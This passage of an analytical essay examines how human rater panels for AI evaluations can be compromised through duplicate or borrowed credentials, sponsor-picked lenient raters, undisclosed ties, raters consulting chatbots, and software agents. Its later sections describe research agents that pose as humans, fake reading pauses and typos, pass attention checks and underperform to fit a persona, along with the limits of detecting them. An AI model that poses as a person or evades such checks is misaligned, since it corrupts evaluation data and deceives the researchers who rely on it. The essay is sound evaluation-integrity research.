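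Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single body controls access. However, someone who enrols honestly with three issuers gets three credentials, each with a different secret. This matters more for small panels. If the cardiology company accepts credentials from any of three issuers, its head of marketing could fill all three slots, at least if the slots required no medical certificate. In a study with 149 raters, like the one by Feng and colleagues, the same person could fill at most three slots, or 2%.

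Supporters reply that the total number of credentials is still limited even with multiple issuers. This is true, and it is enough for a social network trying to keep out thousands of false accounts. For a small panel, the organisers should accept credentials from only one issuer. Issuers could also compare membership lists, but that would recreate the shared identity records the system is meant to avoid.

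The issuer also keeps some identity records, so a leak is still possible, but the risk can fall because fewer organisations need copies. Suppose Weber works for five marketplaces, each with a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one exposes her passport is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. With a single issuer that is as likely to leak as a marketplace, it is 2%. However, one successful attack on the issuer could expose everyone. A government office or medical board that already holds the records is therefore a better choice than a new company that has to collect them.

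Credentials would have protected only part of what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor. The company could have done without the passports, but it would still have had the interviews as long as it chose its experts by interviewing them. Any marketplace that pays its raters directly also needs records such as bank account numbers and dates of birth. In August 2026, Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *Paidwork Under Investigation for Data Breach of Over 23 Million User Records* (2026) announced that a leak at Paidwork, which pays people for small online tasks, might include both, though the announcement comes from a law firm looking for clients. One solution is for a separate firm to pay Weber without seeing her scores, so that the company with the scores never learns her name.

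Digital credentials could even make privacy worse. W3C's technical advisers warn in *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* that bringing government-issued credentials to the web has great potential to cause harm, because they make it convenient for websites to ask for legal identity. A company that can confirm with one tap that a rater is a cardiologist can request the rater's name just as easily, and a rater who needs the work may not refuse.

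### Borrowed credentials

A valid credential may also be held by the wrong person. Another 2023 draft, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, notes that the holder of a credential isn't always its subject, as when a parent holds a child's. The format allows this by design, but it is a weakness if the head of marketing holds two friends' credentials.

Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot forge personhood credentials and that criminals would find it difficult to obtain many of them. That difficulty protects a social network much more than a rater panel. If borrowing a credential costs $200 (an invented figure), someone who wants 10,000 false accounts has to spend $2 million and find 10,000 willing people. The head of marketing already has one credential and needs only two more to fill three places on a panel, which would cost $400.

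Proponents can reasonably reply that an issuer can discourage lending by making the same secret unlock things the owner wouldn't want to share, such as their medical records. The medical certificate also makes lenders harder to find, because the head of marketing now needs three cardiologists who will each lend both credentials. This makes the scheme more convincing for expert panels than for crowd work. But a cardiologist who lends her credentials is unlikely to be caught, since nobody can trace the pseudonym to her.

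### Whether AI evaluations use these credentials

In the three studies by Feng, Patwardhan, Xu and their colleagues, the organisers or their recruiters could identify every rater, and none of the panels relied on personhood credentials.

The clearest proposal to use these credentials comes from Ontology, a company that develops digital identity software. In *The evaluator uniqueness primitive*, it argues that the standards are mature and that AI developers should attach a proof of uniqueness to every human judgement. It names no evaluation that has done so and presents adoption as a choice developers still face. Ontology has an interest in promoting the idea and would probably have mentioned a successful example if it knew of one, so published evaluations likely use the credentials rarely or not at all. Ontology also concedes that there are few reliable figures on how often one person controls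 several rater accounts, which makes it hard to tell how much the credentials would improve existing data.

The company expects the business of running false accounts to collapse, because issuers could revoke credentials faster than cheats could obtain them. But an issuer can revoke a duplicate credential only after someone finds it, and the privacy protections make duplicates from different issuers harder to find.

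Another Ontology article, *Why persistent identity is the missing layer under AI evaluation*, argues that a model can seem to change when the raters have changed, and that raters should carry a lasting identity and a record of past judgements from one platform to the next. The concern is sensible, since a few lenient raters can alter a ranking. But a permanent identity that every evaluator can see conflicts with unlinkable pseudonyms. It would connect all of Weber's work, and one company that knew her name could reveal it to the others. A better compromise would let her prove a summary, such as having rated 90% of 500 gold items correctly, without showing which evaluations the items came from.

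### What pseudonyms hide from readers

Even if every credential is genuine and held by the right person, three raters can agree on their scores or have the same language model score the answers. Proponents can fairly reply that the credential is meant to show only that the raters are different people, and that other methods have to deal with collusion. Some of those methods need names, however. A reader who sees only 02fa…, 7c1e… and b94d… can't check whether the cardiologists share employers, have published together or have taken payments from the company.

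Pseudonyms also weaken the penalties that make a specific declaration useful. If Weber falsely declares that she has no shares in the company, the organisers can exclude the pseudonym 7c1e… from the evaluation, but they cannot report her to a medical board, and she will have a new pseudonym in the next evaluation. Depositing the raters' names with an outside body would restore the penalties. This is probably the best arrangement for a small expert panel, although it gives up the strict form of anonymity that Adler and colleagues require and creates another file that could be stolen.

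Further credentials could help with conflicts of interest, but they are better at proving that a tie exists than that it doesn't. A hospital can certify that Weber works there. If she also advises the chatbot company, she can withhold that credential. To certify that she has no such tie, an issuer would have to check her name against a complete list of the company's employees, advisers and shareholders. Much of that list would have to come from the company, which could leave people off.

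## The view that independence depends on who recruits and pays

A company that could leave names off a list of its advisers usually also chooses the raters, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. On this view, that control matters more than anything an identity check can establish. Anna Weber may be a real cardiologist who fills only one slot, but she isn't independent of the chatbot's seller if it picked her and she hopes it will pick her again.

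The company can shift the result even if every rater is honest. Suppose it tries out 12 cardiologists on a pilot set of answers and keeps the three who accept the most. In HealthBench, individual physicians' acceptance rates had a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If the 12 cardiologists vary as much and the pilot measures their leniency accurately, the three it keeps will have an average acceptance rate about 8 percentage points higher than the average cardiologist's. All three are qualified and give their honest opinions, and none has a stake in the company or has talked to another rater. The bias comes from the selection, so no check on the raters can find it. A company that never rehires harsh raters gets the same effect more slowly.

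### Ties and the records that could reveal them

Other biases come from a rater's ties to someone with an interest in the result. Most of these ties give the rater a reason to be generous, but a rater with ties to a competitor, such as a cardiologist who advises a rival chatbot company, has a reason to reject good answers.

| Tie | Record that could reveal it | What the record may miss |
|---|---|---|
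| Employment or consulting | The company's payroll and list of contractors | Work paid for through another firm |
| Equity | The company's share register and option grants | Shares that a fund or a relative holds |
| Authorship | Databases of publications, patents and software contributions | Unpublished work on the system |
| Kinship | Shared addresses, bank accounts or emergency contacts | Relatives who live apart |
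| Rivalry | A competitor's staff list, or the register of company directors | Informal advice to a competitor |
| Hope of further work | The recruiter's record of past projects, pay and messages | Promises that nobody wrote down |

Readers can search publications and patents themselves if they know the raters' names. The company or the marketplace holds most of the other records, so an outside checker needs access to their files.

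The case of the Mercor manager who recruited his brother and father as "experts" suggests that kinship is especially easy to miss. Forbes reports that he ran the company's account with Anthropic, which was buying training data for its Claude models. Two of Forbes's sources said that Anthropic did not know about the incident, and that the payments to his relatives were discovered because contractors had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic for some projects. If the manager had paid his relatives the normal rate, probably nobody would have noticed them.

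The recruiter can have interests too. Until October 2025, Mercor's project leads, who managed budgets and hired the experts, earned 5% in cash and another 10% in equity on projects with profit margins above 30%, according to Forbes's sources. These terms rewarded leads for hiring cheaper experts and gave them less reason to turn away weak ones. Raters' own declarations of interest could not have covered this incentive, because it belonged to the leads who hired them. Mercor has since replaced the scheme with bonuses based on performance reviews.

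### Raters who don't know who the client is

Raters can declare a tie to a company only if they know the company is involved, and marketplaces often don't tell them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce or check data for AI developers. One of them, a former journalist who uses the pseudonym Katya, worked on several Mercor projects, one of which seemed to involve judging a chatbot's conversations with real users. On her first project, managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

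The interviews suggest that this is normal in the industry. Projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. Some workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they invent a second code name when they discuss a project online. Futurism, citing New York Magazine, also reports that Mercor did not tell its experts whose AI they were training.

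A declaration from such a rater can be honest and still useless. If Weber owns shares in the chatbot company but does not know it is the client, she can truthfully declare that she knows of no conflict. If she later works out who the client is, her contract may forbid her from publicly correcting the declaration.

Keeping the client secret also has an advantage, because a rater who doesn't know whose chatbot she is scoring can't favour it, even if she owns shares in the company. But she may guess who the client is, as the people interviewed often did, and a cardiologist who uses the company's chatbot at work may recognise its style. If she owns shares, she then has a stake in the result that her declaration doesn't report.

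The organisers can ask about ties without naming the client. They could give every applicant a list of 20 companies that make medical chatbots, including the client, and ask about any employment, shares, relatives or research that connects them to each one. Weber would declare her shares without learning which company was the client. An outside body could also compare the raters' names with the client's payroll and share register, so that neither side saw the other's list.

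Workers can hope for further work without knowing who the client is. 科技迷M's article describes workers politely begging supervisors for more hours, some mentioning the rent or a child's birthday. Workers who could not meet new demands lost their place on the project. The news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert whose paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. She said highly qualified colleagues worried openly that a single poorly rated task could end their work.

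People in this position have a strong reason to please whoever reviews their ratings, but high ratings for the chatbot won't necessarily please that reviewer. Most of these accounts concern training data, and a developer that trains a model on ratings wants them to be accurate. When the same developer publishes an evaluation, however, it benefits from high scores. The interviews are therefore good evidence that many raters depend on their recruiters, but only indirect evidence that this dependence inflates published results.

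### How complete declarations are when the payer is known

Doctors provide a better test of declarations because they know which companies have paid them. Researchers can compare the payments listed in the US Open Payments database with what doctors declare in their articles.

*Association of Compensation From the Surgical and Medical Device Industry to Physicians and Self-declared Conflict of Interest* (Ziai et al., 2018) examined the 100 doctors who were paid the most by a group of large device makers in 2015. The next year, these doctors published 225 articles on subjects relevant to the payments and declared the conflict in 84 of them (37%). *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among Oncologist Authors of Reports of Clinical Drug Trials* (Wayant et al., 2018) studied 344 cancer specialists who helped write up trials of newly approved drugs. About a third had not fully disclosed payments from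 the company that sponsored the trial.

Some of these omissions may be innocent. The database contains errors, and a doctor may have thought a payment had nothing to do with the article. The 100 doctors in the first study were an extreme group by design. But they published under their own names, and anyone could look up their payments. A rater whose name never appears in print has less reason to be careful about disclosure. Organisers can probably get fuller answers by asking whether a rater has received money from a particular company, because that question is easier to answer than a journal's general question about conflicts.

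### How much knowledge and interest change scores

An undeclared tie matters only if it changes the ratings. Medical researchers have measured a closely related effect, which is how much assessments change when assessors know which treatment each patient received. The best design for this has a blinded and an unblinded assessor rate the same patients in a trial.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found 16 such trials with usable data, covering 2,854 patients. Most of the outcomes, such as the severity of wrinkles or of an illness, required considerable judgement. On average, non-blinded assessors estimated the benefit to be 0.23 standard deviations higher than blinded assessors did (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). This exaggerated the benefit by 68%, although the interval for that figure runs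 from 14% to 230%.

The gap varied a lot from trial to trial. In ten of the 16, the non-blinded assessors were more favourable. The largest difference was in a trial comparing two wrinkle fillers. Three investigators who judged photographs without knowing which filler each patient had received put the new product's advantage at 0.47 standard deviations. The investigators who had given the treatment and examined the patients in person put it at 1.57. The treating investigators' hopes for the new product may explain much of that difference, but the blinded investigators also saw less detail because they had only photographs.

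Blinded and non-blinded assessors in these trials often ranked patients similarly. In the seven trials with the relevant data, the median correlation between their scores was 0.67. Raters can therefore agree well even when one rater's scores are shifted in favour of one side.

*Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, later extended this work to 66 trials with 9,451 patients. Non-blinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 29% on average (a ratio of odds ratios of 0.71). If half of the untreated patients did badly and blinded assessors found that 41% of the treated patients did, then at that ratio non-blinded assessors would find that only about 33% of the treated patients did.

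Studies that compare different trials give less clear results. Moustgaard (2020) compared blinded and non-blinded trials within the same meta-analyses and found no clear average difference in their results. This method is weaker than having two assessors rate the same patients, because blinded trials may also be larger or more careful in other ways. Still, the conflicting result is a reason not to treat either 68% or 29% as a reliable estimate of the bias.

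These figures also mostly measure the effect of what assessors knew, while this view concerns their interest in the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had two investigators grade how involved each non-blinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much that person wanted a good result. Involvement did not explain why the bias was larger in some trials than in others, though with 16 trials a real effect would be easy to miss. Salazar and colleagues found the exaggeration particularly in industry-funded trials, which is some evidence that funding has an effect.

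An AI rater may hope for a good result less strongly than a surgeon who has just operated on the patient, or more strongly if she owns shares in the developer. The medical results apply best to ratings that need judgement, such as whether an answer is helpful or well written, and much less to checking whether a number matches an answer key.

AI researchers could measure the effect directly at little cost by giving the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters and showing the systems' names to only one group. About 300 ratings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.23 standard deviations, if the ratings were independent. In a second experiment, researchers could pay some raters a bonus linked to one system's success and measure how far their scores moved.

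### How to separate the raters from the sponsor

The company in the cardiology example can pay for an evaluation without controlling it. It would hand the work to an outside organisation, which would proceed as follows:

1. The organisation collects its full fee, or has a neutral party hold it, before anyone rates an answer. The amount doesn't depend on the result.
2. It chooses the 200 questions and collects the chatbot's answers itself.
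3. It recruits a pool of cardiologists and asks about their ties, using the list of 20 companies.
4. It gives all the answers the same format, removes names and other clues, and mixes in answers from competing chatbots and from doctors.
5. It draws the raters for slots A, B and C at random from the pool and gives each of them the answers in a random order.
6. It pays every rater the same fee and replaces one only for reasons it wrote down in advance, such as failing the gold items.
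7. It publishes the result even if the company dislikes it.

The competing answers in the fourth step are essential when a company wants to test only its own product. Without them, raters know that every answer comes from the same chatbot, and a rater who guesses the sponsor can favour all 200. The competing answers also let readers see how the chatbot compares with others even if a rater is generally lenient.

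Blinding can fail even when names are removed, as OpenAI conceded about GDPval. The organisation can test the blinding by asking raters at the end which of two chatbots wrote each answer. Raters who were guessing would get 60 or more out of 100 right less than 3% of the time. A score that high suggests that the blinding failed, and the published result should include the score.

Random selection prevents the company from choosing the three most lenient of 12 cardiologists. The draw might still produce a lenient panel by chance, but it is equally likely to produce a harsh one. The organisation can reduce this risk by using more raters.

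Paying the organisation in advance doesn't remove its hope of further work. If it makes its living from evaluations, it knows that a company that gets a bad result may go elsewhere next time. A fund that many developers pay into, with a board that assigns evaluators, would weaken the incentive to give favourable results. But the developers would have to agree to a board they don't control, and few have an obvious reason to do that on their own.

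### Central review in cancer trials

Medicine already uses a version of this arrangement. In many cancer trials, the main result is how long patients live without their tumours growing. Doctors at each hospital judge tumour growth from scans, and they often know who is taking the new drug. The drug company therefore sends the same scans to a contractor for blinded independent central review.

The contractor removes anything that reveals the treatment or the hospital doctor's opinion. Two radiologists usually read each patient's scans separately, and a third settles disagreements. A written charter fixes the rules before the readings begin.

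The drug company still pays for all this, but blinding gives the radiologists little opportunity to favour its drug. The comparison group provides further protection, because a radiologist who over-reports growth does so in both groups. An evaluation of a single chatbot has no comparison group unless the organisers add one.

*Blinded independent central review of progression in cancer clinical trials* (Amit, Mannino and colleagues, 2011) pooled 27 trials in which both hospital doctors and central reviewers assessed patients. The two groups often disagreed about individual patients but reached very similar estimates of the drugs' effects. The researchers mostly worked for drug companies, which would save money if central review proved unnecessary. The result is still plausible, because radiologists measure tumours under fixed rules, which leave less room for hope to bias the assessment than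 scoring wrinkles does. This suggests spending the most on blinding when an AI evaluation asks raters for overall impressions.

Central reviewers can judge only what they receive. Hospitals often stop scanning a patient once the local doctor decides that the tumour has grown, so the reviewers can't see what a later scan would have shown. The cardiology panel would have a similar problem if a company collected 2,000 answers and sent only the best 200. The ratings would then make the answers look better than they were overall, even if all three raters were independent and honest.

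### What the law requires of evaluators and auditors

MLex (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly don't want AI companies to grade themselves on safety. Three recent sets of rules require the people who check AI developers to have some independence, but none was written with raters in mind.

| Rules | Who has to be independent | Are raters covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | External evaluators of certain general-purpose models | Only if they count as evaluators |
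| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law, and the people they assign | Only if they work on such an audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The firm that audits a large developer's safety measures | Their conflicts appear in the report if they work on the audit |

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU code's safety commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The duty concerns the evaluator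 that the company appoints, and it is much less clear whether it extends to a doctor whom that evaluator pays to score answers.

California goes further in regulating the individuals who conduct audits. The state enacted AB 1405 in September 2026, and from 2029 anyone who conducts a covered audit will have to register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't take on a client if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. While working on an audit, people can't seek or accept a job with the client.

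The last rule is weaker than the one lawmakers first proposed. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets auditors apply for one as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of a job can still influence their work. That version also states that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a prohibited interest.

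Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit, unlike California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only developers that train very large models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings.

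The auditor's report must list the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Readers need similar information about raters, but the developer may redact parts of the published report, for example to protect trade secrets. The act also gives investigators a record of some equity ties, because starting in 2027, large privately held developers must tell the state who owns 5% or more of the company or has owned that much in the previous five years. A rater with a few thousand dollars' worth of shares would be far below that threshold.

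Neither state stops the developer from choosing its auditor and replacing it the next year, the arrangement this view objects to most. Both laws are also about audits of a company's safety procedures. The seller of a heart-disease chatbot could therefore recruit its own cardiologists, pay them a bonus for high scores and publish the result without breaking either law's independence rules, unless the evaluation was part of a required audit. Laws on advertising or medical products might still apply.

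The think tank interface has called for an accreditation scheme to check the competence and independence of outside evaluators in the EU. Such a scheme could include a rule on how evaluators recruit and pay their raters, which would cover the raters without requiring each one to register.

### When insiders may be the better raters

The main objection to this view is that people with ties to a company are sometimes the only ones who know enough. Few doctors specialise in congenital heart defects, and a company that builds a chatbot for them may already have consulted most of those willing to help. The EU code's exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator reflects the same problem. Interface wanted companies to search for four weeks before claiming the exemption, so that it wouldn't be too easy to get.

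A biased expert can be more useful than an impartial rater who misses more problems. Suppose an outsider recognises 60% of a chatbot's dangerous answers and an insider recognises 90%. The insider would let through as many as the outsider only if she approved a third of the dangerous answers she recognised. Few consultants would knowingly approve that much potentially fatal advice, especially if they had to explain each verdict in writing.

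But the insider's mistakes all favour the same company. If the evaluation compares two chatbots, an outsider who misses 40% of the dangerous answers misses them from both, so the ranking may still be right. An insider who is strict with the competitor and lenient with her client could reverse the ranking. Insiders are therefore more useful for finding faults in one system than for deciding which of two systems is better.

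Blinding reduces this bias, but it works least well on insiders, who are the most likely to recognise a system they helped build. Disclosure lets readers take the remaining bias into account, as they can with the researchers who prepared the tasks for LMR-BENCH. If their role is disclosed and the blinding works, insiders are probably better raters of specialised answers than outsiders who don't understand them.

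Organisers don't always have to choose between independence and expertise. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that outside assessment also adds expertise, since evaluators need a broad range of it. A panel could have an insider search for errors and explain each one, then ask two cardiologists without ties to the company to confirm or reject them. Judging an error that someone has pointed out is often easier than finding it. The outsiders should also read a random sample of the answers the insider passed, because a biased insider would do the most damage by leaving errors unreported.

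## Whether the person who was checked is the one who rates

Suppose an outside firm has confirmed that Anna Weber is a cardiologist without ties to the company, and a random draw has given her slot B. These precautions help only if Weber judges the 200 answers herself. Researchers disagree about how often enrolled people do the work themselves, and most of their evidence comes from online surveys rather than AI evaluations.

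### Four ways to pass the checks without doing the work

| Case | What happens | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Account handover | Weber gives her login to an assistant, who rates the answers | A face check during the work |
| Stand-in at the interview | A cardiologist passes the interview, then other people use the account | Comparing the interviewee's face with the rater's |
| Consulting a model | Weber pastes each answer into a chatbot and enters its verdict | Signs of copying, or questions about her reasons |
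| Software agent | Weber gives the link to an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a browser by itself | Signs of automation in the browser |

We have some evidence that people work behind other people's accounts, but we can't tell from it how often this happens on expert panels. Holland & Knight warn about accomplices in job interviews, and a Mercor reviewer saw a group behind one applicant, but both examples come from hiring. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* reports that the company, which sells fraud detection, paid suspicious survey respondents to complete a survey on a live Zoom call. Its staff saw rooms with 10 to 20 computers, where workers who did not speak English helped each other through the screening questions.

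Consulting a model is the hardest case to classify. Weber might ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of her written reasons, or to check a dose that she would otherwise look up in a handbook, and still make every judgement herself. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of AI use in online surveys, counts any model help with a written answer as AI use, because a researcher can't tell polished wording from a wholly generated reply. To enforce a rule, organisers need to state in advance which uses they allow.

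### How often crowd workers used language models

The first measurements date from June 2023, a few months after chatbots became popular. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. The same is true of scoring long chatbot answers.

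To find out who had used a model, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written for an earlier study and summaries ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. In tests it labelled 99% of summaries correctly. They then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It assigned 21 of them (46%) a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%. The published range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds. The 95% confidence intervals span a wider range, from 20% to 61%.

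The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Most of the summaries it labelled synthetic shared little text with the original abstract, so the workers who submitted them were probably not just pasting in pieces of it.

A larger team repeated the task on Prolific in early July 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that 33–35% of 168 workers had used a model. Later in July they divided 720 workers among nine conditions to test countermeasures. These are the estimated shares that used a model in six of the conditions:

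| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use a model and adding an obstacle to using one cut use by a little over 40%, but a substantial minority still used one. Asking people afterwards was even less reliable. Strict rules, such as flagging impossibly fast completion times, identified 31 workers as users, and only 11 of them admitted it. This suggests that many raters would also falsely sign a statement that they had not consulted a chatbot.

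Countermeasures can also lower quality. The summaries that the classifier labelled as synthetic kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it labelled as human. Workers whom the researchers directly asked not to use a model kept fewer keywords. However, a rater panel gains little from better-informed verdicts if they come from a chatbot, because the organisers could have asked the chatbot themselves.

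More recent figures vary widely by marketplace. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and found signs of model use among fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked Prolific participants to avoid AI, they found no signs of it, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference could be due to chance. They also had no independent way to confirm who had used a model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is best treated as an upper limit on model use, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

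Many researchers either don't have the problem in their own data or don't notice it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) asked 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowd workers about their experience. Only 44 had seen responses they attributed to language models. Their most common clue was the writing style, and five had used automated detection tools.

Even the 2023 rate would be serious for a panel of three. If 30% of raters independently let a model decide, 66% of panels would include at least one such rater and 22% would include at least two. Two raters are enough to decide a majority vote, and they would share the chatbot's errors if they used the same one. Cardiologists may behave very differently from crowd workers who earn $1 for a summary. They have reputations to protect, but they also have less free time.

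### An agent that passed as a person

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that software could complete a survey by itself, whereas a rater who consults a chatbot still has to read the page and click. He built an agent around OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, education, income and other characteristics, and it remembered its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It paused for as long as such a person might need to read the page, moved the mouse in a humanlike way, and typed one key at a time with occasional typos and corrections. A single prompt of about 500 words controlled all of this behavior.

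The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question that required humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

It also adjusted how much it appeared to know. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when posing as people with postgraduate degrees and 30% when posing as people who had not finished high school. An agent posing as a cardiologist could probably miss just enough gold items to look like a busy human expert.

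When Xu and Malkin tried agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on their survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions meant for people. Westwood's result shows that a simple instruction can remove this protection.

### Whether agents are already on the panels

Westwood tested whether an agent could answer a survey, but someone who wants to make money from agents also has to get them onto a panel and keep them there. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that this is much harder. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each participant from survey to survey, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across accounts, so an agent needs a credible history as well as good answers. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists what an agent would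 need to get past the checks on the company's own panel, including a verified US phone number, personal details that match public records, a consistent location, and answers that don't change implausibly over time.

This objection is strong if the worry is that one person will run hundreds of invented participants, but much weaker for a small expert panel. Weber already has a phone, a public record and a genuine account, so an agent she runs on her own laptop easily passes most of these checks. Rothschild and colleagues treat an agent that gets its survey link from a person separately from one that operates on a panel with no human involved, but most of the obstacles they describe stop only an agent that has no human helping it.

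Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific and one of Rothschild's co-authors, led an attempt to count the agents. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), he and his colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, in 13 groups. They used a detector built by Prolific. According to Verasight (2026), it looks for automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools and telltale navigation patterns. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The study's abstract gives 11–16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% for every other platform.

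Even the flagged responses may not have come from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the three chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged responses came from the simple scripts that have been a problem in online surveys for decades.

Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He points out that Prolific funded it and has a financial stake in the result, and that outside researchers can't verify its claims because the company hasn't given them access to the detector. Two authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The rest are academics who told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data at the University of California, Davis, and was not involved, called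 the study rigorous.

Rothschild and colleagues make much the same complaint about Westwood, who has withheld his agent's code. Both sides have a reasonable excuse, since publishing the agent or the detector would help cheats. But readers then have to trust Westwood's account of what his agent can do and one company's account of what its detector can catch.

Westwood's evidence that AI is already contaminating surveys is less direct than his evidence that it could. His 2025 paper cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents reported using AI on open-ended questions. He and Samuel Frederick later audited one platform by looking at typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick took no steps to discourage or filter out AI use before reporting a rate, and did not publish their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. A person who pastes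 in a chatbot's reply would also fail a pasting test. This evidence therefore supports the claim that people consult models better than the claim that agents are taking surveys alone. Gordon and Rothschild accept that people consult models, and helped to measure this in the 2023 Prolific study.

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspected that several of 39 Prolific participants were bots because their reaction times in an attention task resembled simulated data. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original researchers conceded that their markers could not establish that bots were present, though they still consider the threat real. An organiser who excludes a rater for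 odd timing could easily make the same mistake.

### What a perfect score on 124 people shows

Gordon told Retraction Watch that the detector had correctly flagged all 125 surveys that agents completed in an earlier test and none of the 124 that people completed. A result of zero false alarms does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the detector wrongly flags a share r of people, the chance of seeing no false alarm among 124 of them is (1 − r)^124. This falls to 5% when:

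r = 1 − 0.05^(1/124) ≈ 0.024

The test therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 2.4%, which is higher than the prevalence Gordon and colleagues reported outside Mechanical Turk. At that rate, 4,800 honest people would produce about 115 flags, and they found fewer than 48. So the test alone can't establish that any of those flags came from agents. On Mechanical Turk, a 2.4% false-alarm rate would explain only about ten of the 64 or so flagged responses. The rate could be higher among ordinary respondents, because Prolific chose participants with its highest approval ratings for the test.

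However, false alarms don't weaken the claim that agents are rare. If some flagged responses came from people, there were even fewer agents than the study reported. The low total also suggests that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of people on those platforms.

The claim would be in doubt if the detector missed agents, and the test of this is much weaker than it looks. The 125 agent surveys came from five agents that each completed the survey 25 times, and repeated runs of one program are not independent tests. Even if the five were a random sample of the kinds of agent in use, catching all of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 45% of those kinds (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). They were not a random sample, since four were commercial products and Prolific built the fifth. Prolific designed its agent to avoid detection, but an outsider with money at stake might try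 methods that Prolific's engineers didn't think of.

### An outside test of seven platforms

Because of a later study by university researchers, we can rely less on Prolific's account. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that people almost never failed and commercial agents often did, then counted the respondents on each platform who failed at least one.

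| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

(The 2.4% in this table is an observed rate, five people out of 211. It matches the limit calculated for Prolific's detector only by coincidence.)

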